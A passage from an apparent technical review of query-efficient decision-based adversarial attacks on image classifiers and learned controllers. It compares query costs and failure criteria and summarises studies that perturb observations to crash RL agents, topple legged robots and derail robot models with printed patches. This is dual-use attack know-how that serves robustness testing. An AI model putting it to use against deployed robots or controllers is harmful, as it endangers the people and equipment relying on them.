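|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

GeoDA does better than HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries and worse at 20,000, as one would expect if treating the boundary as flat helps early on but later limits accuracy. CGBA is the best attack at 20,000 queries when any wrong class counts, but when the attack must produce a chosen class, it does worse than HopSkipJump at 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

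Reza and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the boundary. They traced it in a plane for five images where the goal was any wrong class and for five pairs where the goal was a chosen class. It was nearly flat in the first case, but in the second it was strongly curved and the failing region was narrow. Ten examples are few, but the table is consistent with this explanation. A failure region that takes up little of the input space is probably more like a single target class than like "any wrong class", so the right-hand half of the table seems the better guide to it.

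### Searching along rays

Sign-OPT and RayS (both 2020) don't follow the boundary. They look for the direction $v$ with the smallest radius

$$g(v) = \inf\{r > 0 : c(o + r v) = 1\},$$

which is how far one has to go from the nominal input in that direction before the model fails. Sign-OPT tilts the current direction slightly in many random ways and records only whether each tilt shortens the radius. One query is enough for that, because if the tilted point at the current radius fails, the boundary is no farther away. The attack combines these answers into an estimated slope, much as HopSkipJump combines its probes.

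RayS allows only directions in which every input value moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with all values moving up, then tries reversing the whole direction, each half, each quarter, and so on, keeping any change that shortens the radius. The number of possible directions is finite, so the method doesn't need a slope or a smooth boundary. It measures distance as the largest change to any single value.

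RayS suits an attacker who accepts any wrong class, but most rays never reach a particular target class. Yuan and colleagues tested 200 points along each ray. With directions taken from images of other classes, 21.5% of rays reached the target class on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% did on ImageNet. With directions taken from a real image of the target class, the shares rose to 38.7% on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet.

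Their attack, GuidedRay, therefore uses its first queries to find a usable ray. It takes a reference image of the target class, alters it by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours, and records whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the nominal image. These signs give a direction. GuidedRay tests one point on the ray, at the same straight-line distance from the nominal image as the altered image, and drops the direction if the model doesn't return the target class. Once a direction passes, it applies the search procedure from RayS.

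The table gives the share of 1,000 targeted attacks that succeeded. The largest allowed change to any value was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
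| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to RayS, which had no reference image. GuidedRay does much better with more reference images. With 30, it succeeded on 77.4% of the ImageNet images within 5,000 queries. The gain comes from better starting points, since the search that follows is the same.

### Searching in a latent space

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs CGBA's semicircular search on an autoencoder's latent codes instead of on pixels. The autoencoder's encoder network compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder network turns the code back into an image.

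A decoder never reproduces an image perfectly, so they don't submit its output directly. If $G$ is the decoder, $z_0$ the code of the nominal image $o$ and $z$ the code under test, the attack queries

$$o + G(z) - G(z_0).$$

The decoder's errors largely cancel, and at $z = z_0$ the formula returns the nominal image exactly. The paper calls the difference between the two decoded images a chord. It argues that chords double the dimension of the search space, from $k$ to $2k$ for codes of length $k$, but its theorem shows only that the dimension is at most $2k$. In an attack on one image, $G(z_0)$ is fixed, so the reachable images form a shifted copy of the set of decoder outputs, which has at most $k$ dimensions.

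With 10,000 queries to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the latent search reached a median distance of 1.77 for any wrong class and 11.2 for a chosen class. Khine and colleagues report 5.32 and 74.1 for CGBA in the same tests. These baselines look too weak. Reza and colleagues got 0.86 for CGBA with any wrong class, on the same type of network and with the same budget, and 9.47 for CGBA-H with a chosen class. Both are better than the latent search's results. The two studies used different images, but that hardly explains the sixfold gap between their CGBA results for any wrong class.

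When a starting code misses the target class, the targeted version also adjusts it by gradient descent on a classification loss. An attacker who sees only decisions would need a substitute model to do this. The evidence that the images look better is stronger. After 10,000 untargeted queries on ResNet-50, the structural similarity to the original image was 0.997, where 1 means identical.

### Where query costs stand

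As of late 2026, an attacker who accepts any wrong class on an undefended ImageNet classifier needs a few thousand queries. After 5,000 queries, CGBA's median distance was 1.44, an average change of about one brightness level out of 255 per pixel value. Forcing a chosen class takes several times as many queries. CGBA-H's distance was 21.83 after 5,000 queries, or about 14 levels, and it needed 20,000 queries to get below 3.

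Models trained to resist attacks are much harder to fool. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, GuidedRay succeeded in 5.7% of targeted attempts within 5,000 queries, and none of the four older attacks in the test exceeded 1.3%.

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) minimises the number of changed pixel values rather than distance. It starts from a failing image and restores groups of pixel values to their originals, keeping each restoration if the image still fails. A small network trained by reinforcement learning sets the size of the groups. On CIFAR-10, 61% of the targeted attacks succeeded with at most 1% of the values changed.

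### Narrow, curved and split failure regions

These costs come from image classifiers, whose failure regions are easy to hit. The methods cope differently with less convenient shapes.

| Method | Region narrower than the probe radius | Sharply curved boundary | Region in several pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Few probes fail, or none, and the estimate of the normal is useless | The normal holds only near the boundary point, so steps become short | Normally stays in one piece, but a long step can land in another by luck |
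| qFool, GeoDA | Same problem with the normal | The line from the nominal input can miss the region | Finds another piece only if the line happens to cross it |
| CGBA | Same problem with the normal | Never moves away from the nominal input, but gains little per round | Finds another piece only if the semicircle crosses it |
| Sign-OPT | Small tilts already leave the region, so the slope is useless | The slope holds only for very small tilts | Small tilts stay in one piece |
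| RayS | Uses no probes, but its rays can miss the region | No effect if a permitted ray hits the region | Can switch pieces, since every ray starts at the nominal input |
| Latent search | Same as CGBA, with the radius measured between codes | Same as CGBA, and the decoder can add curvature | Can't reach a piece that no decoded change enters |

The shape of the failure region affects how far each method gets in one round. Suppose each method starts from the disc's boundary point (0.667, 0.537) and knows the normal exactly. GeoDA's line from the nominal input passes 0.37 from the centre of the disc and never hits it. CGBA's semicircle leaves the disc after less than 9 degrees, which reduces the distance to the nominal input from 0.468 to 0.463. CGBA-H gets to 0.453 and HopSkipJump to 0.450. On a flat boundary, GeoDA and CGBA would both have found the closest failure in that round.

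HopSkipJump's default probe radius $\delta$ is too large for small failure regions when there are few dimensions. If the failure region is a ball of radius $R$, a probe from its surface fails only if the cosine between the probe direction and the inward normal is at least $\delta/(2R)$. Random directions typically have a cosine of magnitude around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a useful share of probes fails only if $R$ is larger than about $\delta\sqrt{d}/2$. With the default $\delta$, this threshold is the distance to the nominal input divided by $2\sqrt{d}$.

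The ball only has to be larger than about 1/776 of the distance for a 224 by 224 colour image, but larger than about a quarter of it for the four starting values of a cart-pole. If no probe fails, every $\phi_b$ equals $\bar\phi$, so all the weights are zero and there is no estimate. A tester can choose a smaller radius, but must then run the binary search to a finer tolerance, because probes all on the same side of the boundary contain no information about its direction.

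Binary search along a ray has a different weakness, since it can miss a failure region that the ray enters and then leaves. In the two-disc example, the diagonal ray from the nominal input passes through the second disc, centred at (0.35, 0.7). An attacker who scanned the whole ray would find this disc, which is the closer of the two and which the Boundary Attack missed. But the ray enters the disc when both coordinates have grown by 0.15 and leaves it when they have grown by 0.20. A binary search that starts from a point far out on the ray finds no failure there, so it has no failing point from which to search back towards the nominal input. The method works reliably only if the ray stays in the failure region once it has entered, which is plausible when failure means "any wrong class" but not when the failure region is isolated, like this disc.

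### Noisy answers

All of these methods also rely on the same input giving the same answer every time. But some classifiers add randomness as a defence, and the outcome of a controller's episode can depend on chance.

HopSkipJump works poorly with even a little noise in the classifier's answers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues flipped a random share of the answers from an MNIST classifier and measured the median distance after the attack, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. PopSkipJump is their modified version of the attack.

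| Answers flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The binary search is the step most sensitive to wrong answers. One wrong answer sends it into the wrong half of the line, and it never goes back. By HopSkipJump's rule, a search on a 28 by 28 image takes 15 queries, so with 5% of answers flipped, more than half of all searches contain at least one error, although a late error does little harm. The estimate of the normal is much less sensitive because it averages over many probes. If a share $\nu$ of the answers is wrong, reaching the same accuracy takes $1/(1 - 2\nu)^2$ times as many probes, which is 23% more at an error rate of 5% and four times as many at 25%.

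PopSkipJump therefore replaces the binary search with a statistical model of the line between the failing and the nominal input. The model has three unknowns: where the boundary lies, how gradually the probability of failure changes across it, and how often answers are wrong regardless of position. After each answer, the attack updates its estimates and picks the query that should be most informative about them. It stops when further searching would use more queries than it would save in probes, then calculates how many probes it needs to match the accuracy HopSkipJump achieves without noise.

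With 5% or 10% of answers flipped, this took about a third more queries than plain HopSkipJump. Repeating every query and taking a majority vote is far less efficient, because it repeats queries as often at easy points as at difficult ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested defences that randomly drop parts of the network, add noise to the image or crop it. Against these defences, PopSkipJump found failures about as close as those HopSkipJump found on the undefended networks, although at high noise levels an attack could take a million queries.

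If the probability of failure changes gradually across the boundary, small probes give nearly random answers, so PopSkipJump uses much larger ones. On MNIST, its probe radius is about a quarter of the distance to the nominal image, compared with about a thousandth in HopSkipJump. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that probes of this size did not noticeably worsen results on noise-free image classifiers. They note that the boundary's curvature limits how large the radius can be, so the direction is hard to estimate when the failure region is small and outcomes are noisy, because large probes miss the region and small ones need many more repetitions.

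## Applying the attack to a controller

A boundary attack needs a yes-or-no test for failure. An image classifier fails when it predicts the wrong class, but for a learned controller the tester has to define failure, usually by looking at either one action or a whole episode.

### The two failure criteria

The action criterion looks at a single decision. If $\pi$ is the controller and $o$ an ordinary observation, a changed observation $o'$ counts as a failure when the controller acts differently:

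$$c_{\text{action}}(o') = 1 \quad \text{if } \pi(o') \neq \pi(o).$$

The attack treats the controller as a classifier whose classes are its actions. Each query evaluates the network once. A starting observation that fails is easy to find, since any observation that leads to a different action will do.

The episode criterion looks at the outcome of a complete run. Here the input $x$ is an initial condition or a disturbance sequence:

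$$c_{\text{episode}}(x) = 1 \quad \text{if the episode under } x \text{ ends in failure.}$$

A failure is now something that matters, such as a fallen pole, but every query costs an episode.

The two criteria can give very different failure regions for the same network. A working cart-pole controller has to push left about as often as right. If it pushes left at $o$, the action criterion counts every observation where it pushes right as a failure, which is roughly half of the observation space. The failure boundary is then the surface where the controller switches direction, and a controller without such a surface couldn't balance the pole. Under the episode criterion, the same network may have no failures among the standard starts.

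### Why a changed action often does no harm

A boundary attack with the action criterion searches for the smallest change to the observation that flips the push. It will usually find one where the controller was already close to switching, and where the two pushes are likely to be about equally good.

Even a clearly wrong push does little on its own. With the standard cart-pole's masses and force, one push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 17 degrees per second. Pushing the wrong way instead of the right way therefore makes a difference of 34 degrees per second, which adds about 0.7 degrees of tilt over the next time step. That is a small part of the permitted 12 degrees, and the controller can correct it at the next step.

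Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, distinguish attacks on a component, such as the learned controller, from failures of the whole system. They point out that even with a well-trained controller, an attack on the component need not make the system fail, because a different action can be just as good. For example, a car can sometimes pass an obstacle on either side.

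The effect can be extreme. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes an attack on a controller that charges and discharges a building's battery. The controller reads 31 quantities, such as temperature, electricity price and the battery's charge, and chooses one of 20 levels of charging or discharging. Each episode covers a year of recorded hourly data. The table gives the building's results relative to its results without a controller; lower is better.

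| Condition | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Any other action, first attack | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Any other action, second attack | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Worst action at every step | 3.27 | 2.93 |

The two attacks that counted any change of action as a success changed about 99% of the controller's actions but raised consumption by only 3% and 6%. The second is a 2019 method that uses gradients to follow the decision boundary, so it is closely related to the Boundary Attack.

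With 20 graded levels, the nearest boundary tends to lead to a neighbouring level, and charging the battery slightly more than planned does almost no harm. To do significant damage, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a second agent to pick the worst action at each step, then changed the observations until the controller took it. These changes had to be about ten times as large. Temperature readings, for instance, were off by several degrees at every step, which an operator would notice.

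### Continuous actions need a threshold or bins

Many controllers output a number, such as a steering angle or a charging rate, instead of choosing from a list. Almost any change to the observation changes that number a little, so nearly every input counts as a failure under the plain action criterion. Broda-Milian and colleagues conclude that attacks that look for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary are unsuitable here, because a single continuous output has no such boundary.

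A tester can create one, though. The simplest way is a threshold $\tau$ on the change in the action:

$$c_\tau(o') = 1 \quad \text{if } |\pi(o') - \pi(o)| > \tau.$$

The distance that the attack finds depends on the threshold $\tau$. For a smooth controller and a small $\tau$, the nearest failure is about $\tau / \|\nabla \pi(o)\|$ away, so halving the threshold roughly halves the distance. Distances measured with different thresholds therefore aren't comparable, even for the same controller.

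Dividing the output into bins is another option, but it treats similar actions unequally. Suppose the charging rate runs from −1 to 1, in 20 bins of width 0.1. An action of 0.299 moves to another bin if it changes by 0.001, whereas an action of 0.25 has to change by 0.05. An attack would report a much closer failure in the first case, although the controller may be equally sensitive in both.

The bifurcation method of Broda-Milian and colleagues reduces the controller's output to a choice between charging and discharging, a distinction that matters more for a battery. For a controller with 20 levels, they add a layer that passes on only the highest score among the charging actions and the highest among the discharging ones. For a continuous output $y$, they replace it with the pair $(y, -y)$ and treat the larger of the two as the decision. Any attack designed for a two-class classifier can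 then work on the controller.

The test used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and limits how far each reading may move. The limit was 0.05, and most readings were scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Controller | Attack | Steps with charging reversed | Electricity consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Direct | 27% | 1.02 |
| Continuous | Two-output | 95.7% | 1.24 |
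| 20 levels | Direct | 4.2% | 0.89 |
| 20 levels | Two-output | 26.1% | 0.96 |

The attack on the continuous controller was much more harmful when it had to reverse the action, between charging and discharging, than when any change counted as success. That attack used gradients, but the same criterion would also give a decision-based attack the boundary it needs, at $y = 0$. Reversal is an imperfect measure of harm, because a switch from slight charging to slight discharging also counts.

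The controller with 20 levels was more robust in both tests. In a further test with smaller changes, its consumption rose by 0.025, compared with 0.104 for a continuous controller trained with the same algorithm. The comparison is imperfect because the continuous controller needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward. The 20-level controller also had little advantage on sudden swings in demand, which rose by 0.142, compared with 0.156 for the continuous controller.

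### What a query costs

The episode criterion avoids these questions about what a changed action means, but it is slow. The table shows how long query budgets from image classification would take if each episode lasted 30 seconds and the tester ran one at a time.

| Queries | What they achieve on ImageNet | Time at 30 seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | CGBA finds a close failure of any wrong class | 1.7 days |
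| 20,000 | CGBA-H finds a close failure of a chosen class | 6.9 days |
| 1,200,000 | The original Boundary Attack converges | 417 days |

A budget of 20,000 queries thus takes 600,000 seconds, or just under seven days of continuous running. Somebody would also have to put a physical robot back in place 20,000 times. If a fast simulator runs a cart-pole episode in a tenth of a second, 20,000 episodes take 33 minutes. Running many simulators in parallel speeds up HopSkipJump's batches of probes, but its binary searches still have to run one query after another.

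If gusts of wind or sensor noise affect the outcome, a single episode reveals less about how likely the controller is to fail at that input. To tell a failure probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5, a tester needs roughly 100 episodes at the same input, or 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. PopSkipJump handles random outcomes more efficiently than simply repeating each query. In a simulator, the tester can also fix the random seed so that the same input always gives the same outcome, but the failures the attack then finds may disappear under a different seed.

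Attacking with a sequence of disturbances, one per time step, multiplies the number of dimensions by the number of steps. For the 2,000 sensor readings of a full cart-pole episode, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' approximation gives a cosine of 0.18 between the estimated and true boundary normals after 100 HopSkipJump probes, compared with 0.98 for a single observation. At 30 seconds per episode, the probes take 50 minutes.

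A tester can shrink the search by holding each disturbance for several steps. If the force on the cart can change only every 25 steps, 20 numbers describe the whole sequence, but the search then misses any failure that needs faster changes. *Zero-One Attack* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) reduces the dimensions differently, by running a gradient-based search through the network inside a gradient-free search. It is not a black-box attack, because the inner search needs the network's gradients. On a simulated running robot with the strongest defence then available, the attack lowered performance 195% more than the best earlier attack.

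### Early attacks on game-playing networks

Most researchers have avoided the cost of episodes by searching for changed actions and running episodes only to measure the damage. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, did this on six Atari games. Their attacker sees the probability that the network gives to each action, so the attack is score-based. For a frame in which the network prefers action $a$, it tries to raise the gap

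$$D = \max_{b \neq a} p(b) - p(a),$$

where $p$ is the probability after the frame has changed. Once $D$ is positive, the network prefers another action and the search stops. A decision-based attacker would see only the sign of $D$, and so couldn't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

The attack changes one or a few pixels per frame. A genetic algorithm starts with ten random candidates, keeps the best, and recombines and alters them, using up to 400 evaluations of the network. To save effort, the attacker targets only frames in which the network scores one action much higher than the others. In Pong, this happens when the ball is close to the paddle.

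In Breakout, changing a single pixel in six of about 535 frames cut one network's average score from 224 to 13.7. The attack uses one evaluation per frame to choose the six, then at most 2,400 more to search them. By contrast, changing 99% of the building controller's actions hardly mattered. In Breakout, a wrong move as the ball arrives loses a life, and the attacker can pick that moment. The harm from a changed action therefore depends on the task and the timing at least as much as on the network.

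Qu and colleagues also started some searches from the change that had worked on the last attacked frame. This sped up the search considerably, and sometimes the old change worked without any further search. A boundary attack could probably benefit too, because the old change would often give it a starting point that already causes a failure and is close to the nominal input.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, assumed an attacker with less access, who can watch the controller play but can't query it. They rejected decision-based attacks because they considered continuous querying infeasible in reinforcement learning. That is true for an attacker who can only watch, but a tester with a copy of the network can query it as often as necessary.

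Their attack uses a substitute model, a network trained on 500 recorded episodes to predict the controller's next action from its recent observations and actions. Its predictions were right 93% of the time on the cart-pole, 86% on Space Invaders and 97% on Pong. They used the substitute's gradients to compute changes to the observations, then fed the changed observations to the real controller.

On the cart-pole, the transferred changes flipped more actions than Gaussian noise of the same size, but across the games they lowered the scores no more than the noise did. Zhao and colleagues saw this as a criticism of earlier work too, and argued that every such attack should have to beat random noise. They suggest that the attack did no better on the games partly because the substitute was trained only on examples of the controller playing well, so its predictions get worse as soon as the attack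 pushes the game into unfamiliar states. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such changes tend to overfit the substitute, so they exploit quirks that the real controller doesn't share.

The substitute was more useful for the precise task of altering a particular action several steps later, which the attacker could often do by changing one observation. But Zhao and colleagues note that putting the controller on a different trajectory often did little to lower its score.

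Random noise doesn't always do as much damage as an attack. Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained a substitute model on recorded data from the battery controller. Random noise had no significant effect on consumption at any size they tried, up to 0.2 per reading. The attack based on the substitute eliminated the controller's benefit at about 0.13 for the version with 20 levels, and at 0.05 to 0.06 for the continuous versions. Noise pushes the charging rate up as often as down, which may be why its effect averages out over a year.

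### Learning an attack from safe demonstrations

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes an attack that does not query the controller, but this attack tries to cause unsafe states rather than changed actions. It targets controllers trained with safe reinforcement learning, which teaches a controller to earn reward while keeping its safety violations below a limit.

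The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, and also needs access to the same kind of task environment. From these it trains three models:

- a score that separates the states in the recordings from states that the attacker's own learner visits
- a substitute controller, which is that same learner after training
- a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

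At each step of an episode, the attacker searches for a small change to the observation that makes the substitute choose a bad action. An action is bad if the dynamics model predicts that it leads to a state unlike those in the safe recordings. The search takes 25 gradient steps through the three models, and the real controller receives only the final altered observation.

Safety cost is the number of time steps in which the controller breaks a rule, such as by exceeding a speed limit or crossing the edge of a corridor. The table gives averages over 50 episodes for the smallest and largest changes in the main comparison.

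| Task | No attack | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

Episodes last 300 steps in the first four tasks, so at worst the controller broke a rule in more than four fifths of its steps. Fan and colleagues' demonstration-based attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and size of change. It lost on CarRun at the smallest size and on DroneRun at the two smaller ones. On DroneRun with changes of up to 0.10, the attack caused a cost of 65.6, while uniform noise reached 128.8 in a separate test with fewer episodes. The attack beat both of the attacks that could use the controller's internal estimates of reward and cost in only seven of the 15 combinations.

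These experiments also show how easily a tester can choose the wrong episode criterion. On DroneRun, the controller's reward rose from 829 to 964 as the attack grew stronger, while its safety cost rose from under 9 to 256. A tester who defined failure as a low reward would have missed the problem. A cut-off on the total safety cost can also miss failures. On DroneCircle, stronger attacks ended 94% of the episodes early, and the total cost fell because shorter episodes have less time to collect violations. A sensible criterion would count an early crash as a failure whatever its total cost.

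Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot left its track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of five under random noise and none of 20 without an attack. Simpler attacks through the same substitute drove it off the track in 10 of 25 runs. The attacker altered the compressed version of the camera image inside the robot's software, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could do the same by changing the scene.

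### Attacks on large robot models

Newer robots often use much larger networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a series of movements. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacks three world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. The attacker can query the model and sees the movements as numbers. This is much more information than a yes-or-no answer, so the attack isn't decision-based.

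The attack tries to push the planned movements as far as possible from what they would have been. If $J(\delta)$ is that distance for a change $\delta$ to the image, the attacker picks a random direction $u$, queries the model at $\delta + cu$ and $\delta - cu$ for a small $c$, and estimates the slope as

$$\frac{J(\delta + cu) - J(\delta - cu)}{2c}\, u.$$

In this attack, each pair of queries shows how steeply the objective rises in the direction tested, whereas HopSkipJump's probes only show which side of the boundary a point is on. The attack can therefore make progress even far from a boundary. Each time the robot plans its next movements, the attack uses 17 queries, made up of eight pairs and one query on the original image. No pixel changes by more than about 8 of 255 brightness levels.

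The success rate of the model that outputs only movements fell from 96.5% to 43.1% on 40 simulated manipulation tasks. For the other two models, which also output a predicted future, Li and colleagues report the effects of random noise and of an attack with full access to the gradients.

| Model | No attack | Random noise | Black-box attack | Attack with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future and movements together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
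| Predicts the future first | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

They describe the noise as much weaker than the attack, but it caused nearly three quarters of the drop in both models. Zhao and colleagues' warning from 2019 therefore still applies. The attack had less effect on a second set of tasks, where the movement-only model's success rate fell from 92.1% to 84.4%.

Speed is another obstacle for a real attacker. With 32 queries per plan instead of 16, the search took about 29 seconds each time. An attacker can pause a simulator for that long, but usually not a moving robot. Li and colleagues note that their code also collects many statistics and that these times are not optimised. They ran the attack only in simulation, for safety.

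An attacker can prepare a printed patch in advance, which avoids the problem of speed. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed natural-looking patches that make a robot freeze or move in a chosen direction. The attacker again sees the numeric movements. Each patch has to work across many recorded scenes, and the search uses 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 in total. This is practical because each query evaluates the model on recorded images. If every query were a 30-second episode, the search for one patch would take 71 days.

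OpenVLA, a widely used open model, failed in 86.0% of its simulated runs with the patch in view, compared with 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. Part of the effect therefore comes from having any unfamiliar picture in the scene. An older query-based method produced a failure rate of only 42.3%, barely more than the harmless patch. Han and colleagues also stopped a real robot arm by putting the printed patch in front of the camera, and the arm resumed its task when they took the patch away.

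### Training an adversary

An attacker can also use episodes to train an adversary. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a network to make four-legged robots fall. At every step, the network receives the same observations as the controller and outputs the next disturbance. This method needs no gradients from the controller, but training takes a very large number of simulated episodes.

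The adversary's reward penalises every step before the robot falls, so the criterion for judging an episode also serves as a training signal. Extra terms reward tilting, shaking and overloaded joints. These work like a score, giving the adversary feedback as it brings the robot closer to a fall. Without the terms for tilting and shaking, training took 650 rounds instead of 240. Shi and colleagues also tried reversing the controller's own reward, but that adversary learned to make the robot walk badly and never made it fall.

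On a simple walking controller, four standard tests that apply random pushes of up to 100 newtons caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary succeeded every time. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics tried to topple the robot with a joystick, only three managed it within five minutes. Noise is a very poor substitute for an attack here, unlike in the Atari games. The sequences that make the robot fall must be rare among random ones, even though they contain no unusually strong push.

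A second controller, from a team that won an underground robotics contest, was harder to topple. The adversary could give it misleading commands, falsify its orientation readings by up to 3 degrees, or push the robot's feet. No single kind of disturbance was enough, but any two together were, so testing one kind at a time would have found no failures.

Shi and colleagues then scaled down the false orientation readings. When combined with misleading commands, errors of up to 3 degrees toppled the robot in simulation and in reality, but errors of up to 2 degrees did not. This is a crude boundary search that uses the episode criterion and follows a single line from a failing input towards the nominal one. It places the boundary between 2 and 3 degrees for that attack only, since a different sequence might still succeed within 2 degrees.

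Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, reduce the number of real episodes that a trained attacker needs. They train one network to generate changes to camera images and another to estimate how much reward the controller will lose, with part of the training for both done in a learned simulation of the environment.

### HopSkipJump on a running controller

At least one experiment applies a decision-based boundary attack to a controller in a closed loop. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) includes HopSkipJump among four attacks on a self-driving agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. In this experiment, a changed camera image counts as a failure if the agent misclassifies it, which is a form of the action criterion. The search does not use the verdict on an episode, such as whether the car crashed.

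How HopSkipJump would perform with the episode criterion therefore has to be inferred from the algorithm. Some consequences seem fairly safe.

Queries get longer as the attack proceeds. A failing episode stops when the pole falls, so a strong disturbance makes for a short query. Close to the boundary, the pole falls late or not at all, and a query takes nearly the full 500 steps. HopSkipJump makes most of its queries close to the boundary, so its average query should take almost as many steps as a successful episode.

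The probes also vary the forces that come after the pole has fallen. These forces don't affect the outcome, so varying them only adds noise to the estimate of the normal. The tester can avoid this by recording when the pole fell and probing only the forces before that step. As the attack moves closer to the nominal input, the pole falls later and more of the forces affect the outcome, so the normal becomes harder to estimate.

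Which failures count as close also depends on how distance is measured. HopSkipJump normally uses straight-line distance, under which a constant force of 1 newton over 500 steps is about as far from zero as a single push of 22 newtons. If the tester instead measures distance by the largest force at any step, the constant force is 22 times closer. The attacks on safe controllers and walking robots limit each value separately, which favours long sequences of weak disturbances. An attack using straight-line distance might find a few strong pushes instead, revealing a different weakness in the same controller.

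Most of these difficulties disappear when the input is an initial condition, which for the cart-pole is only four numbers. Starting the attack would be harder, because it needs an initial condition from which a well-trained controller fails.

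## Finding the first failure

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need a failing input to start from, which is easy to find for an image classifier. If any wrong class counts, random noise will usually work on the first query, because any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels except the correct one is a failure.

A good controller succeeds almost everywhere in its operating range, so a random input from that range is unlikely to fail. Starting states from which recovery is impossible are easy to find outside the range, but an attack that begins there can reach only the flaws connected to those states through other failing inputs. To reach any other flaw, the tester has to find a failure within the operating range, which can take more effort than the rest of the attack.

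### The cost of random testing

Suppose each random input fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. Let $E$ be the expected number of trials up to and including the first failure. The tester always runs one trial and, with probability $1-p$, is then back at the beginning. So

$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}.$$

A controller that fails once in 10,000 episodes takes 10,000 episodes on average to catch failing. The actual number varies widely. The chance of seeing no failure in $N$ trials is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$ for small $p$. That is 37% after $1/p$ trials, 14% after $2/p$ and 5% after $3/p$. (Uesato and colleagues put the chance after $2/p$ trials at more than 50%, but the limit they use gives 14%.)

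The same formula gives a bound when every trial succeeds. The largest failure rate that would still produce $N$ successes in a row 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After $N$ trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show that the crash rate is below one in 100 million miles, the carmaker would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash.

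A bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) ran 400 simulations of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They varied the starting position, heading, clouds and time of day, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline. These runs put the rate of early failures below 0.75% for such conditions. They give no bound for smudged or altered images, where Julian and colleagues found failures.

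### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

Suppose the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 and the only failures lie in a ball of radius $r = 0.05$ inside it. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that a random input fails is the volume of the ball,

$$p = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2 + 1)}\, r^d,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Inputs | Share of the cube that fails | Expected trials | Time at 30 seconds per episode |
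|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79% | 127 | about an hour |
| 4 | 0.0031% | 32,000 | 11 days |
| 10 | $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$ | 4 trillion | 3.8 million years |

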